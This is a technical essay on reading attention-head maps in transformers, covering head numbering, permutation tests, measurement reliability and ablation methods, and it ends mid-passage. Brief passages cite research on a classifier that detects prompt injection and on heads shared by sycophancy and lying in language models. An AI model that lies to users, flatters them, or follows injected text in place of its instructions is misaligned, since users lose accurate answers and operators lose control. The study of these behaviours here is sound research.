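Under grouped-query attention, the heads of a layer aren't fully interchangeable. Moving a set of keys and values means moving all the query heads that use it, as *VFold* (2026) notes. *More Value per Key* (2026) reorders whole groups before merging some of them, and the reordering alone leaves the attention part unchanged. Query heads can also trade places within their group. With 32 query heads in eight groups of four, these rules permit $8! \times (4!)^8$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$, of the roughly $3 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders.

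The usual numbering puts the members of a group side by side, so neighbouring cells can be related. In groups of four, heads 1 to 4 share their keys and values, but head 5 belongs to the next group. Elhelo and Geva found relations shared among grouped heads in Llama-3.1, including suppressive variants. For example, one head might promote a country's capital while its neighbour suppresses it. This is plausible because the two heads share a value matrix but have separate output matrices, so they can write the same information with opposite signs.

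Four adjacent bright heads in such a model may be one finding rather than four, so an estimate of how many matches to expect by chance should count groups instead of heads. If each of 32 layers has one bright group, chosen at random from eight, 62 pairs of layers are expected to share a group number. Group numbers are as arbitrary as head numbers are in other models.

Some designs go further and attach a fixed setting to each head number. The best-known example is ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, which lowers a head's attention to a token in proportion to its distance. If $s_{ij}^{l,h}$ is the match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$, then

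$$A_{ij}^{l,h} \propto \exp\left(s_{ij}^{l,h} - m_h\,(i-j)\right).$$

The slope $m_h$ depends on the head number but not on the layer. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) list the published ALiBi models and find that most use the same slopes in every layer. In the smallest BLOOM model, which has 16 heads per layer, the slopes run from $2^{-0.5}$ for the first head to $2^{-8}$ for the last. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is about 71 for the first head and 0.4 for the last. Before the weights are normalized to sum to one, this penalty leaves the token with about two thirds of its weight in the last head and almost none in the first.

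Heads with steep slopes act as a sliding window over the most recent tokens. Schröder and colleagues calculate that, if the query-key match is zero, the first head's attention weights round to exactly zero at distances of 124 tokens or more, and the last head's at 22,358 or more. Swapping the learned weights of two heads would change such a model unless their slopes were swapped too. A map of attention distance should therefore show lines at fixed head numbers, and those lines would reflect real differences between the heads.

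In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) found lines of this kind in four BLOOM models. The score was the average attention to the first token, which acts as an attention sink: many heads place most of their attention on it regardless of content. Counting from zero, the high cells were mostly at heads 9 to 15 in the two models with 16 heads per layer, and at about heads 20 to 30 in the two with 32. Each of these head numbers had high scores in more than half of the layers, which is far too regular for chance.

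Schallon's explanation is doubtful, though, because it describes these heads as having the steepest slopes. By the formula in the same paper, they have the flattest (head 15 has a slope of $2^{-8}$, or 0.0039). A simpler account is that only heads with flat slopes can attend to the first token of a long text at all. Schallon also reports that changes spread between layers along the same head number, and attributes this to the heads using the same slice of a projection matrix. But every layer has its own matrices, and every head takes input from the whole residual stream. In BLOOM's design, heads with the same number share only their slope.

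This exception does not apply to most current language models. According to Schröder and colleagues, the default is now rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position. In its usual form, it does this the same way in every head of a layer.

### Testing a reported cluster

*Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* studies TransTab, a transformer for tabular data with six layers of eight heads. It trains the model on 40 datasets and shows head maps for three of them. For pendigits, which records pen strokes of handwritten digits, it reports that importance is concentrated in the first heads of each layer. For PC3, which describes software code, head 4 scores high in layers 0 to 2 and head 1 scores high in the upper half of the layers. But the paper's general conclusion is that important heads are scattered and their positions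 vary between datasets.

The score identifies heads that matter. In 116 of 160 comparisons, removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved the most accuracy. But this doesn't show whether a head's index number matters.

The pendigits map comes from a model trained with "soft tuning", which multiplies each head's output by a gate. With $I^{l,h}$ for the importance score, the gate is

$$\xi^{l,h} = \frac{I^{l,h}}{\sqrt{\sum_{h'} \left(I^{l,h'}\right)^2}}$$

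apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An important head keeps more of its output, which may make it more important still. This could explain why a few heads dominate a layer. It can't explain why they should be the first ones, because the formula treats all eight heads alike.

Chance is hard to rule out from the maps alone, because the probability of a match depends on how many cells count as high. If each layer of the PC3 map had one high head, the probability that it had the same number in layers 0, 1 and 2 would be 1 in 64. If three of the eight heads in each layer were high, an average of about 0.4 head numbers would be high in all three layers by chance, so a match would not be surprising. Chance is also harder to rule out because the three maps were selected from 40 datasets.

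The study reports neither a chance test nor repeated training with other random starting weights. Repeating the training would be the most direct check. Ten runs on pendigits would give 60 layers, each with a top head. By chance, the first head would be the top head in an average of 7.5 layers, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. If it were the top head in 20, a head's number would clearly matter.

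A second experiment could show why by swapping the starting weights of the first and last heads in every layer before training and keeping everything else the same. If the high scores move to the last head, they came from the starting weights, but if they stay with the first head, something in the program treats that position differently. Apart from rounding and the random dropout in training, a model without per-head settings should produce the same map with the two heads exchanged.

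### Scaling, averaging and sorting

The gates in the tabular study would remove layer bands from a map, just as layer-wise scaling does. If a layer's eight heads are equally important, each gets a gate of 0.35, however much the layer matters.

A layer profile doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, but its averages can hide a single strong head. Plotting the highest score in each layer next to the average helps reveal such a head. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out, so a head at 0.5 and another at −0.5 average to zero, just like two heads that do nothing.

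Schröder and colleagues average over layers at each head number when they measure how much of each head's attention has rounded to zero. This makes sense because each head number has the same slope in every layer. In a model without such shared settings, the average for "head 7" would combine unrelated heads.

Sorting the heads in each layer by score makes it easier to see how many score high. A layer band is still a band after sorting, but a head-specific function becomes a line at the top rank, as in the renumbered table above. A reader who doesn't notice the sorting will think the line shows that the function favours one head number. Sorting would also produce a gradient like the one on the sycophancy map even if the scores were pure noise. If the scores of 32 heads are random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest averages 0.97 and the lowest 0.03.

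Sorted maps also don't show which head is which. The top cell of layer 12 may be one head on a map for antonyms and another on a map for translation, so two sorted maps can't show whether the functions share heads. Printing the original head number in each high-scoring cell solves this, as does using one map's head order for all the others. One can avoid the false gradient by ranking the heads on half of the texts and plotting their scores on the other half.

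Another way to keep both axes readable is to report the layer and the head as separate numbers. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) do this in an influence score for a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, text written to make a language model disregard its instructions:

$$S^{l,h} = \Delta^{l,h} \cdot C^{l,h} \cdot \alpha^{l}$$

The first factor, $\Delta^{l,h}$, measures how far the head's output pushes the decision towards "injection" (positive) or "benign" (negative). $C^{l,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output. $\alpha^{l}$, the layer's weight, is the layer's share of what all attention layers add to the residual stream.

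The last two factors distinguish patterns that can give the same value of $S$. For example, in a layer with a weight of 0.3 and ten heads that contribute equally, each head gets $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. In another layer, with a weight of 0.06, a head that contributes half the output also gets $0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.03$. If $\Delta$ is the same for all these heads, their cells look identical on a map of $S$. The two factors show that the heads in the first layer contribute equally, while the head in the second is dominant in a layer with little weight.

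A few heads dominated in the classifier, particularly in the deeper layers. In layer 11, head 6 had the largest share of the layer's influence for harmless texts that the model classified correctly, and head 2 had the largest share for attacks that it caught. The same head could push the classification in either direction depending on the text, so averaging over texts can also hide its influence.

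The evidence that $S$ identifies the most important heads is mixed. Removing the six heads with the highest $S$ on detected attacks made the classifier miss 257 more of about 10,000 attacks, compared with 161 when Bouger and colleagues chose the heads by $\Delta$ alone. Removing the top six heads for correctly classified harmless texts reduced the number of correct answers by only nine out of about 20,000. The product $S$ may also count the size of a head's output twice, because a large output tends to raise both $\Delta$ and $C$. The separate layer weights and head shares are useful even if $S$ is not the best way to rank heads.

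## Measuring how much depends on the layer

A head map's appearance depends on its colour scale, and two readers may disagree about whether a row of fairly bright cells is a band. Two numbers make the comparison less subjective.

The layer share is the fraction of the variance in a head map that lies between layers and not between heads of the same layer. Take a map with $L$ layers of $H$ heads. If $\bar S^{l}$ is the mean score of layer $l$ and $\bar S$ the mean of all cells, then

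$$\text{layer share} = \frac{H\sum_{l}\left(\bar S^{l}-\bar S\right)^2}{\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\left(S^{l,h}-\bar S\right)^2}.$$

Statistics textbooks call this ratio eta squared. It equals 1 if heads within each layer have identical scores but the layers differ, and 0 if heads differ but every layer has the same mean.

The effective number of heads describes a single layer:

$$N_{\text{eff}}^{\,l} = \frac{\left(\sum_h S^{l,h}\right)^2}{\sum_h \left(S^{l,h}\right)^2}$$

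It is 1 if one head holds the whole score and $H$ if all heads hold equal parts.

### Three maps with the same layer profile

The following maps are invented to illustrate the two numbers. Each has four layers of four heads, and every cell outside layer 3 is 0.05.

| Map | Scores in layer 3 | Mean of layer 3 | Layer share | Effective heads in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
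| Two heads | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 2.4 |
| One head | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.4 |

The layer profile is 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 in all three maps, so plots of their layer averages would be identical. The mean of all cells is 0.10 in each map, and the numerator of the layer share is $4 \times (3 \times 0.05^2 + 0.15^2) = 0.12$. Only the denominator changes, from 0.12 for the even map to 0.28 for the two-head map and 0.60 for the one-head map. The scores in layer 3 add up to 1 in each map, so the effective number of heads is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. That sum is 0.25, 0.41 and 0.73 for the three maps, in the same order.

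The effective number of heads depends on the score's zero point. Adding 1 to every cell of the one-head map raises the number for layer 3 from 1.4 to 3.7, while the layer share stays at 0.20. The number therefore makes sense only when a score of zero means "no effect". Probe accuracy on a yes-or-no label should first be reduced by 0.5, the accuracy of guessing. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum, so it is best to count heads with positive and negative scores separately.

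*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a related measure, the entropy of the heads' shares $p_h$ in fetching information from a text:

$$E = -\sum_h p_h \ln p_h$$

If 20 heads contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, $E$ would be $\ln 20$, or about 3.00. For Llama 3.1 8B, $E$ was 3.82, equivalent to $e^{3.82}$, or about 45, equally active heads in the whole model. Entropy gives weak heads more weight than the sum of squares does. With entropy, the effective number would be 2.8 for the two-head map and 1.8 for the one-head map.

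### Why one strong head can look like noise

The layer share of the one-head map has nothing to do with the size of the bright score. If one cell lies $d$ above all the others, the numerator is $d^2(L-1)/(LH)$ and the denominator is $d^2(LH-1)/(LH)$. The $d^2$ cancels, and the layer share is

$$\frac{L-1}{LH-1}.$$

For the four-by-four map this is 3/15, or 0.20, whether the bright cell is at 0.06 or at 0.85.

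Shuffling the cells of any map at random gives the same layer share on average. A map of $LH$ cells can vary around its mean in $LH-1$ independent ways, of which $L-1$ are differences between layers. On average, shuffling spreads the variance evenly over all $LH-1$. A layer share close to this chance level may therefore come from one strong head or from random numbers.

The effective number of heads hints at whether the differences between scores are just noise. If the four scores in a layer were random numbers between 0 and 0.1, the effective number would usually be about three, compared with 1.4 in layer 3 of the one-head map. But some kinds of noise produce occasional extreme scores, so only a second measurement can show whether the same head scores highest again.

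The chance level also differs between models, from 0.077 for GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, to 0.030 for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. A layer share of 0.20 is well above chance in both. Subtracting the chance level from the layer share and dividing the result by 1 minus the chance level puts models of different sizes on the same scale. The three invented maps then score 1.00, 0.29 and 0.00.

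### Shuffling all cells to test for a layer effect

A permutation test shows whether a layer share is higher than chance would make it. One shuffles all cells across the grid, computes the layer share of the shuffled map and repeats this $R$ times. If $b$ of the shuffled maps have a layer share at least as high as the original, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) uses this formula to compare selected heads with random ones in models that read both images and text. The added 1 counts the original map among the possible arrangements, so $p$ can never be zero. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.048 with 20 random draws and 0.004 with 250.

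The probabilities for the invented maps can be calculated exactly. The even map has four high cells, and only four of the 1,820 possible placements put them all in one layer, so $p$ is 0.002. In the two-head map, the probability that both high cells land in the same layer is 3 in 15, or 0.20. Every shuffle of the one-head map has a layer share of 0.20, so $p$ is 1 and the test detects no layer effect, however bright the cell is.

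Scores for random sets of heads can also vary a lot from draw to draw. Kadir and Sonntag built random sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. They forced the heads in each set to attend to one part of an image and measured how far the model's answer followed. Single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so we would learn very little from comparing the selected set with just one of them.

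A low $p$ shows that high scores cluster in layers, but not that one particular layer is special. Heads in the same layer share their input, so they aren't independent measurements of what that layer does. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, had this problem when comparing layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B with three other layers, each with 24 heads. Each head's score was how much more attention it gave to a passage when the task required knowing the passage's language. The highest score in layer 39 was 4.5 times the median of the other layers, but when Mazaheri shuffled all 96 heads, a randomly chosen layer reached 3.46 on the same comparison. The median of layer 39 was only 1.90 times the median of the others, and its highest score was 1.16 times theirs.

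Mazaheri gives no $p$-value for any of these ratios because a claim about a layer has to rest on a comparison between layers, and there were only four. Even if layer 39 came first on every measure, chance alone would put it first one time in four. Counting the heads that responded did not clearly distinguish layer 39 either. In that layer, 23 of 24 heads shifted their attention towards the passage, but so did 21 of 24 and 20 of 24 in two of the other layers.

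### Shuffling heads within each layer

To test whether head numbers matter, one can shuffle the cells only within layers. This doesn't change the layer means or the layer share, so the test needs a different measure. One option is to count the high cells at each head number and take the largest count. Doing the same in every shuffled map accounts for a reader picking the most striking line.

This test should show no significant effect in most models, because head order is arbitrary. A low $p$ suggests that the heads have fixed settings tied to their index, as in ALiBi models, or that someone sorted the map before plotting it. Under grouped-query attention, the shuffle should move whole groups of heads.

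Shuffling within layers can also show whether shared layers explain the overlap between two lists of top heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests this for sycophancy and lying. In a Gemma 2 model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both behaviours, while two unrelated rankings would share 1.1 on average. The paper shuffled the heads within each layer 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced as much overlap. The result was the same in all eight models, the largest of which have 5,120 heads. Shared layers alone therefore can't explain the overlap. The same test would show how much of the weaker overlap between function-vector and concept-vector heads comes from shared layers.

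Neither shuffle can show whether the heads within a layer really differ, because both take the scores as given and only rearrange them.

### How noise lowers the layer share

Even if all heads in a layer have the same true score, measurement error will make their cells differ, so the band looks patchy and the layer share falls.

Split-half reliability measures the size of this problem. It is the correlation across heads between two head maps, each computed on a random half of the texts. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, computed it for two scores, with 64 documents in each half. The structural score measured how closely a head's output points in the direction of its own value vector for the current token. The causal score was the change in the model's loss after removing the component of the output in that direction.

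| Model | Heads | Structural score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.997 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 0.994 | 0.419 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.991 | 0.531 |

Basavaraj and Kumar call a causal score reliable at 0.6 or above and unresolvable below 0.3. By that standard, a causal-score map made from this amount of text is usable for GPT-2 but doubtful for the two Pythia models. Two larger Pythia models reached 0.67 and 0.63 with half as many documents, so small models aren't necessarily easier to measure.

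The effect on the layer share follows from the definition. Suppose the errors in different cells are independent and equally large. If a fraction $r$ of the map's variance is real and the rest is error, then approximately

$$\text{measured share} \approx r \cdot \text{true share} + (1-r)\cdot\frac{L-1}{LH-1}.$$

Noise pulls the layer share towards the chance level. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a perfect band has a true share of 1, but its measured share would be only 0.46 at a reliability of 0.42, which is about what Basavaraj and Kumar found for Pythia-160M. A reader could easily mistake the band for a mixed pattern.

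Using both halves of the texts together reduces the error. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full data from the correlation between halves:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it for repeated tests of language models. It turns 0.42 into 0.59, and the measured share of the perfect band would rise to 0.62.

A split-half correlation can be high because of differences between layers alone. If layer 3 has a strong band, the band will appear in both halves, and the two maps will correlate well even if all differences between the layer's heads are noise. Subtracting the layer mean from every cell in each half before correlating them removes this effect. A high correlation then means that the same heads stand out from their layer in both halves, while one near zero means that the measurement detected no stable differences between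 heads of the same layer. This check can also distinguish between the two explanations of a layer share at the chance level, since a truly strong head will be strong in both halves.

Noise weakens correlations between different maps too. If two maps have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. For Pythia-160M, Basavaraj and Kumar found a correlation of 0.149 between the structural and causal scores. Dividing this by $\sqrt{0.994 \times 0.419} = 0.645$ gives an estimated true correlation of 0.231. They treat this as a rough guide, because the 0.149 was computed from all the documents and the reliabilities from halves of them.

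Rounding can do the opposite and make heads look more alike than they are. Tan and colleagues warn that bf16, a number format common in large models, can give distinct heads indistinguishable scores. They used fp16 instead. Between 0.5 and 1, fp16 values are about 0.0005 apart, compared with 0.004 for bf16.

Reliable scores can still depend heavily on their definition. Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads by their attention to the relevant part of an image, and the rankings from two halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When they measured attention from the question, for example, instead of the last token of the prompt, the new top 100 typically shared only 49 heads with the original.

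### What cut-offs do to a map

Many studies reduce a head map to a list of the top $k$ heads, which can make a band look head-specific. For the invented band from the first section, a top-two list includes heads 1 and 4 of layer 3 but omits heads 2 and 3, which score almost as high.

In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) notes that "a ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top", even when there is nothing to find. The paper measures how much each head of Qwen3-14B matters when the model assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. As a check, Saha Roy applied the same procedure to places in the text where the model wasn't choosing a code. Even after correcting for multiple tests, Saha Roy still found 309 heads with a positive effect and 282 with a negative one, together 37% of all heads. Some heads matter almost everywhere, so Saha Roy subtracts each head's score at these neutral places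 before ranking.

The choice of $k$ can decide whether a result counts as significant. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examines 192 heads of Gemma 4 31B and counts how many of four heads selected by ablation also rank among the top $k$ for copying text. At $k = 15$ there was one, which chance would produce 28% of the time. At $k = 20$ there were two ($p = 0.055$), and at $k = 31$ all four ($p = 0.0006$). The paper had fixed $k$ at 38 beforehand, which gives $p = 0.0013$. It also shuffled the scores 10,000 times, taking the best result across several cut-offs and several scores for each shuffle. This test gave $p = 0.013$, which is still significant but ten times as high as for the fixed cut-off.

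The number of heads in a "circuit" is just as sensitive to the cutoff for including them. In Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* counts three heads when the cutoff is 50 times the baseline selectivity for the task, and six when it is 30 times.

Overlaps between two lists need the same care. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Kadir and Sonntag compared the scoring rules of two published methods for finding heads that attend to images. The rules' top 20 lists shared only two heads, or 10%, which suggests different mechanisms. Their top 100 lists shared 38%. Part of this increase is due to chance, because the percentage that two unrelated rankings share is proportional to the number of heads compared, making it five times as high for 100 heads as for 20.

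Repeating the analysis at several cut-offs shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of cut-off. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) normally selects the top 3% of heads. It repeated its main experiments with 1% to 10%, in steps of one percentage point, and reached the same conclusions. Adding more task-recognition heads raised accuracy until about 7%, so a shorter list would have missed heads that contribute. The layer share needs no cut-off because it uses every cell.

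### Adjusting for layer: heads with nearly fixed attention

A correlation between two head maps can come from the layers, from differences between heads in the same layer, or from both. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, separated these sources. They wanted to make training cheaper by giving some heads a fixed attention pattern that no longer depends on the text. Heads whose attention hardly changes from one text to another seemed the best candidates, so they scored each head by its attention variance:

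$$S_{\text{var}}^{l,h} = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}^{l,h}(n) - \bar A_{ij}^{l,h}\right)^2$$

Here $A(n)$ is the head's attention pattern on text $n$, $\bar A$ is its average over all $N$ texts, and $T$ is the number of tokens in a text.

Li and colleagues tested a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, halfway through its training. They replaced one head's attention pattern at a time with its average and measured how much the loss on new text increased. Of the 144 heads, 118 were eligible because a compact formula could reproduce their average pattern closely enough. Across these heads, attention variance and the increase in loss had a rank correlation of 0.723.

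Differences between layers alone could have produced this correlation. If the early layers had low attention variance and replacing their heads did little harm, the two maps would correlate even if all heads within a layer were interchangeable. Li and colleagues therefore removed the differences between layers, in effect subtracting each layer's mean rank from the ranks of its heads, and correlated what remained. The correlation was 0.733, almost the same as before. So within a layer, replacing heads with more variable attention tends to do more harm.

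They then also adjusted for entropy, which measures how evenly a head spreads its attention over the text. A head that spreads its attention widely gives each token a small weight, and small weights can't vary much. Entropy and variance had a correlation of −0.798. After this adjustment, the correlation between variance and cost fell to 0.543. How widely heads spread their attention therefore accounts for some of the relationship within layers, but much of it remains. All three correlations come from a single training run.

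These correlations show that heads within a layer differ in a way that matters for the outcome. Attention variance also depends on the layer. Li and colleagues selected the 36 heads with the lowest variance in each of three training runs. In each run, 21 to 24 of these heads were in the first four layers, where an even spread would put 12. The map is therefore a mixed case, with more low-variance heads in some layers and clear differences inside each layer.

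Comparing two stages of training separates the effect of the layer from that of the particular head. Of the 36 heads selected after a quarter of the training, 30 or 31 were still selected at the midpoint. Two random selections from the whole model would share nine on average. If the random selections had the same number of heads in each layer as the actual ones, they would share about 13. The layers therefore account for roughly four of the matches beyond the first nine, and the particular heads for about 17.

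The choice of heads also affected the finished model. When Li and colleagues picked heads at random, keeping the number picked in each layer the same, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose nearly twice as much as with the low-variance heads.

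## Testing the reading by removing heads and layers

It takes several kinds of removal on the same layer to tell whether a function is duplicated across its heads, divided among them or performed by only one. A map of single-head removals can't show this on its own.

### The runs to make

For a layer with $H$ heads, the test has five parts:

1. Run the intact model.
2. Remove each head alone, which takes $H$ runs.
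3. Remove all heads of the layer together.
4. Keep only one head of the layer and remove the others, again in $H$ runs.
5. Remove random sets of heads, equal in number to the set under test, from the same layer and from other layers.

Each run needs a target task that should depend on the function and a control task that shouldn't. With 32 heads per layer, the first four parts take 66 runs per task for one layer and 2,081 for all 32 layers of a model. Removing single heads in every layer, and doing the other runs only for the layers in question, takes fewer runs.

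Suppose that removing heads 3 and 7 lowers accuracy by 30 points. If removing random pairs from the same layer lowers it by 28, the choice of heads within that layer hardly matters. If removing random pairs from other layers also lowers it by 28, the layer isn't special either, and the task is just easy to disrupt. Each comparison needs many random draws, since single draws can differ widely, as Kadir and Sonntag found. Removing a whole layer leaves no other heads in it to sample, so the comparison is with $H$ heads spread over other layers and with other whole layers.

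### A layer of four heads

A hypothetical model has 90% accuracy on the target task, and one of its layers has four heads. Removing the whole layer lowers accuracy to 40%, a drop of 50 percentage points. The table lists the expected results under four explanations.

| Explanation | Remove one head | Keep one head | Sum of the four single drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads are copies | 90 | about 90 | 0 |
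| The heads add equal parts | 77.5 | 52.5 | 50 |
| Head 2 does the work | 40 for head 2, 90 for the others | 90 for head 2, 40 for the others | 50 |
| The task needs all four heads | 40 | 40 | 200 |

If the heads are copies, removing any one has no effect because the other three still perform the function. If they add equal parts, each contributes 12.5 points, so removing one gives 90 − 12.5 and keeping only one gives 40 + 12.5. If head 2 performs the whole function, the score depends only on whether head 2 is present. The last row describes a function that works only when every head contributes, like the name in the first section that needed four units of logit.

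When the four heads are copies of each other, a map of the accuracy lost by removing each head alone is blank at this layer, although the layer matters as much as in the other three cases. A second map, showing how far accuracy stays above 40 when each head is the only one left, would have a bright band there. When the task needs all four heads, the first map has the bright band and the second is blank, so it is worth plotting both.

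Real layers often fall in between. If heads 1 and 2 are copies of each other and the other two do nothing, removing any one head still gives 90, but keeping only one head gives 90 only if it is head 1 or 2. The four first-layer heads from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* were partly redundant, since the drops from removing each one separately added up to about half the drop from removing all four together.

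A layer with many heads can also look blank because each head contributes little. If 32 heads add equal parts of the same 50 points, removing one lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points. That drop would be hard to see, because an accuracy near 90 measured on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about one point. Keeping only one head distinguishes this case from one where the heads are copies, because accuracy would be 41.6 if they add equal parts and about 90 if they are copies.

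### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Researchers can remove a head by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many texts (mean ablation), or its output on another text (resample ablation).

Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and later layers lead the model to output "are" if the value is above 5 and "is" if it is below. Zero ablation sets the value to 0. The model then outputs "is" every time, so a test with only singular subjects would show no effect. A value of 0 is also far outside the range that later layers normally receive, so it may disrupt functions unrelated to grammar.

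Zero ablation may remove part of a head's output that does not depend on the text. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which searches for sets of heads whose removal garbles a model's output, notes that the heads of GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models have a bias $b_V$ in their value vectors. Because attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector $W_O b_V$ at every position, and zeroing the head also removes that vector.

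Mean ablation sets the value to 5, which keeps the constant part and removes the distinction between singular and plural. But this works only if the average includes both kinds of sentence. The average over plural sentences alone is 6, so using it changes nothing on those sentences, even though the head determines the answer.

Resampled ablation sets the value to 4 or 6, both of which occurred in training. If half the replacement texts have a singular subject, half the draws leave the answer unchanged and the other half push the model towards the wrong one. A single draw can therefore make the head look either irrelevant or fully responsible for the answer. Averaging over many draws still mixes the effect of removing correct information with the effect of adding false information.

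Papers don't always mean the same thing by these names. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, describes its procedure as mean ablation, but it replaces a head's attention weights and not its output. Each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i+1} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

with tokens numbered from zero. The head still copies information, but it no longer chooses where from. The study does this to random sets of four, six or all eight heads in each layer, with three draws per size. There are 70 possible sets of four, so three draws give only a rough idea of how much the choice of heads matters.

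### Layers reduced to a single head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) made early use of several of these runs in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They studied an English-to-French translation model and a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. They zeroed each of these 96 heads in turn and measured the change in BLEU, a score for the overlap with human translations. Only eight removals changed the score significantly at the 0.01 level, where chance alone would produce about one. Four lowered the score and four raised it. The largest loss was 0.53, from a starting score of 36.05.

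Reducing any one layer of BERT to its best single head lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Most layers of the translation model could also be reduced to one head with little loss. The exceptions were mainly in the attention that links the two languages. Keeping only one head in the last layer of that attention lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, which shows that the layer's function depends on several heads.

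If one of the other layers works with a single head, its heads may be copies of each other, it may depend on that head alone, or the layer may hardly matter. Removing the whole layer would have identified layers that hardly matter, but the layer-by-layer experiment doesn't include that test. It also reports only the best of the 12 or 16 heads, so it doesn't show whether any other head would work as well, as it would if the heads were true copies.

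The layers also can't all be cut to one head at once, which would mean removing more than 90% of the model's heads. When Michel and colleagues removed heads across the whole model, starting with the least important by the output-times-gradient score, they could remove only about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell noticeably. This may be because layers can compensate for heads missing from other layers, so each can lose most of its heads only while the rest of the model is intact.

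### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) later observed this kind of compensation directly in *The Hydra Effect*. They removed one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer then contributed more to the answer. This also happened in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

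*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces part of the mechanism in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three heads, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Two later heads, L10H7 and L11H10, work against them by lowering the logit of words that the model is already about to repeat. With the name movers gone, there is less to suppress, so these two heads push "Mary" down less and part of the lost logit returns. If $x_c$ is what a later component $c$ adds to the gap between the logits of the two names before the removal and $y_c$ what it adds afterwards, its share of the repair is

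$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two suppressing heads account for 39% of the total. Compensation therefore doesn't require a spare copy of the missing head.

A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the right token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares this with the change in the final logit after resampled ablation:

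$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the ablation removes a direct effect of 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. On a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair.

Self-repair can make even the removal of a whole layer misleading. If head 2 of the invented layer performed the function alone but a head two layers later took over when it was missing, accuracy would stay at 90 whether head 2 or the entire layer was removed. Repeating the removal with the later heads held at their outputs from the intact model tests for this. If accuracy then falls to 40, the layer mattered and the later heads had been compensating for its removal.

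### Five heads out of a thousand

Despite this redundancy, a few heads can matter a great deal in large language models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models. The table shows how accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed when they zeroed the five heads their method ranked highest. The last column is the average loss on four control tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. All losses are in percentage points.

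| Model | Intact accuracy | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 0.2 |

The maths results are poor support for Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models concentrate capabilities in fewer heads. The share of intact accuracy lost falls from 69% in the smallest Llama model to 52% in the largest.

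The study needed only 100 runs to search the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, because it removed about 2% of the heads at random in each run and worked out afterwards which of them mattered. Let $y_m$ be the accuracy in run $m$, and let $\Phi_{mj}$ be 1 if head $j$ was missing in that run and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that the effects of missing heads roughly add up:

$$y_m \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{mj}\,x_j$$

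Here $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $x_j$ the change from removing head $j$. With more heads than runs, many sets of $x_j$ fit equally well. Lasso regression deals with this by adding a penalty on the total size of the $x_j$, which sets most of them to zero:

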